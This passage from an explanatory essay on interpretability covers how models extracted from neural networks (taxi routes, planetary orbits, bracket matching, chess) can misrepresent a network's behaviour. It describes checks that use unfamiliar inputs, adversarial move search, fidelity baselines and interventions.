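Strengthening the correct position signal after each turn raised the compression score from 52% to 69% and success with detours from 63% to 72%. That supports the explanation, but many failures remained even though the researchers supplied the correct position. The explanation also doesn't work for the networks trained on shortest paths. In the one without traffic, the researchers could reliably identify only 13% of intersections from the hidden states. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a more consistent map when a network is also trained to predict its own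 next hidden state.

### A different formula for every sample

A formula extracted from a network's outputs can depend on which inputs the researchers sampled. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and ran symbolic regression on its predictions.

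Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers got a different formula from each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

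The network probably did not contain five strange laws of gravity. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the network's answers follow no simple rule, and a different sample can produce a different formula. The experiment also tested what the network learned from further training, so it doesn't show how the network predicted orbits before that training.

### Extracted models that hide a network's mistakes

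An extracted model can also do better than the network on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman and colleagues simplified the bracket network by giving all the attention to the highest-scoring position. The simplified version matched the original on new patterns and was slightly more accurate on strings with deeper nesting.

On deeply nested inputs, the original network often gave the correct bracket the most attention but also attended to others. Suppose a round bracket gets 40% of the attention and three square brackets get 20% each. The square brackets get 60% in total, so the network may close a square bracket. The simplified version ignores the square brackets and correctly closes the round one. Someone who studied only the simplified version would expect the network to handle deep nesting better than it does.

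In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games and used linear probes to read the positions of the pieces from the last layer. They then played against the networks, choosing legal moves that made the probe as inaccurate as possible. Some networks replied with illegal moves. For networks trained on the three largest datasets, over 80% of these moves were also illegal on the board read by the probe. A chess program based on that board would have avoided most of the mistakes, so it would have predicted the networks' behaviour poorly.

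The choice of score can encourage this error. Marzouk notes that some experiments judge an extracted automaton by whether it is equivalent to the one the network was supposed to learn. An automaton that leaves out all of the network's mistakes gets a perfect score by that standard.

Scores for circuits can have a similar effect. Rai and colleagues measure a circuit's margin for the right answer over a wrong one, relative to the full model's margin, so a circuit that does better than the model can score above 1. Averages can also conceal differences. If the model's margins on two prompts are 2 and 6, a circuit with margins of 6 and 2 still scores 1 when the baseline is zero, because both average 4. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that standard scores sometimes favour the circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

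### Checks on unfamiliar inputs

The simplest check is a test set that differs from the extraction data in a known way, such as length, nesting depth or the order of events. *Position* (2026) recommends changes that preserve the proposed mechanism but break shortcuts that could imitate it. Changing one property at a time helps, because Friedman and colleagues' bracket results varied with the type of change.

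The network's accuracy is a useful baseline for fidelity on such a test set, because a model that is always right would match the network's answers exactly that often. If the network is 75% accurate on deeply nested brackets, an extracted model with 75% fidelity predicts the network's behaviour no better than the correct solution does. Scoring fidelity separately on the network's right and wrong answers shows whether the extracted model reproduces its mistakes.

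Hidden states can help researchers choose which changes to the input to test. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that attention patterns on familiar inputs indicated which rule a small network would follow on unfamiliar ones. The patterns were predictive even when the network did not rely on them to apply the rule.

Test sets still miss rare failures, so the next check is to search for them. Balogh and Jelasity searched by choosing, at each turn, the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. One network, trained on 10 million random games, made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on test games, but the search led it to make an illegal move in 97% of games. Random opponents caused an illegal move in 67% of games, and opponents that always played the move to which the network gave the lowest probability did so in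 52%. Vafa and colleagues used this last strategy for their harder detours, so surviving those detours is limited evidence that a network follows the rules.

The search also succeeds more often when it starts from an unusual position. Against a network trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in about 38% of games that began with openings from the training data and in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves.

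We can test an extracted model this way by replacing the rules of chess with the model's predictions and searching for inputs on which the network is likely to do something the model rules out. If the model is meant to describe the network, we should revise it to fit a counterexample even when the counterexample turns out to be the network's mistake.

In internal extraction, researchers can use an intervention to find what the simplified network left out. On inputs where it disagrees with the original, they can restore the discarded directions one at a time and see which ones make the answers match again. The inputs have to include rare cases. In the taxi network, a random sample of 1,000 ordinary states would contain only about one in which the route was already long and the destination still far away.

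Beckmann and colleagues studied routes that had gone wrong. In about a quarter of the illegal turns, the signal for the correct intersection was still the strongest, so a model that recorded only the strongest signal would have predicted a legal turn. Removing the weaker signals for other intersections cut the probability of an illegal turn by about 90%. The researchers also made random changes of the same size to check that the improvement did not come from disturbing the hidden state in general.
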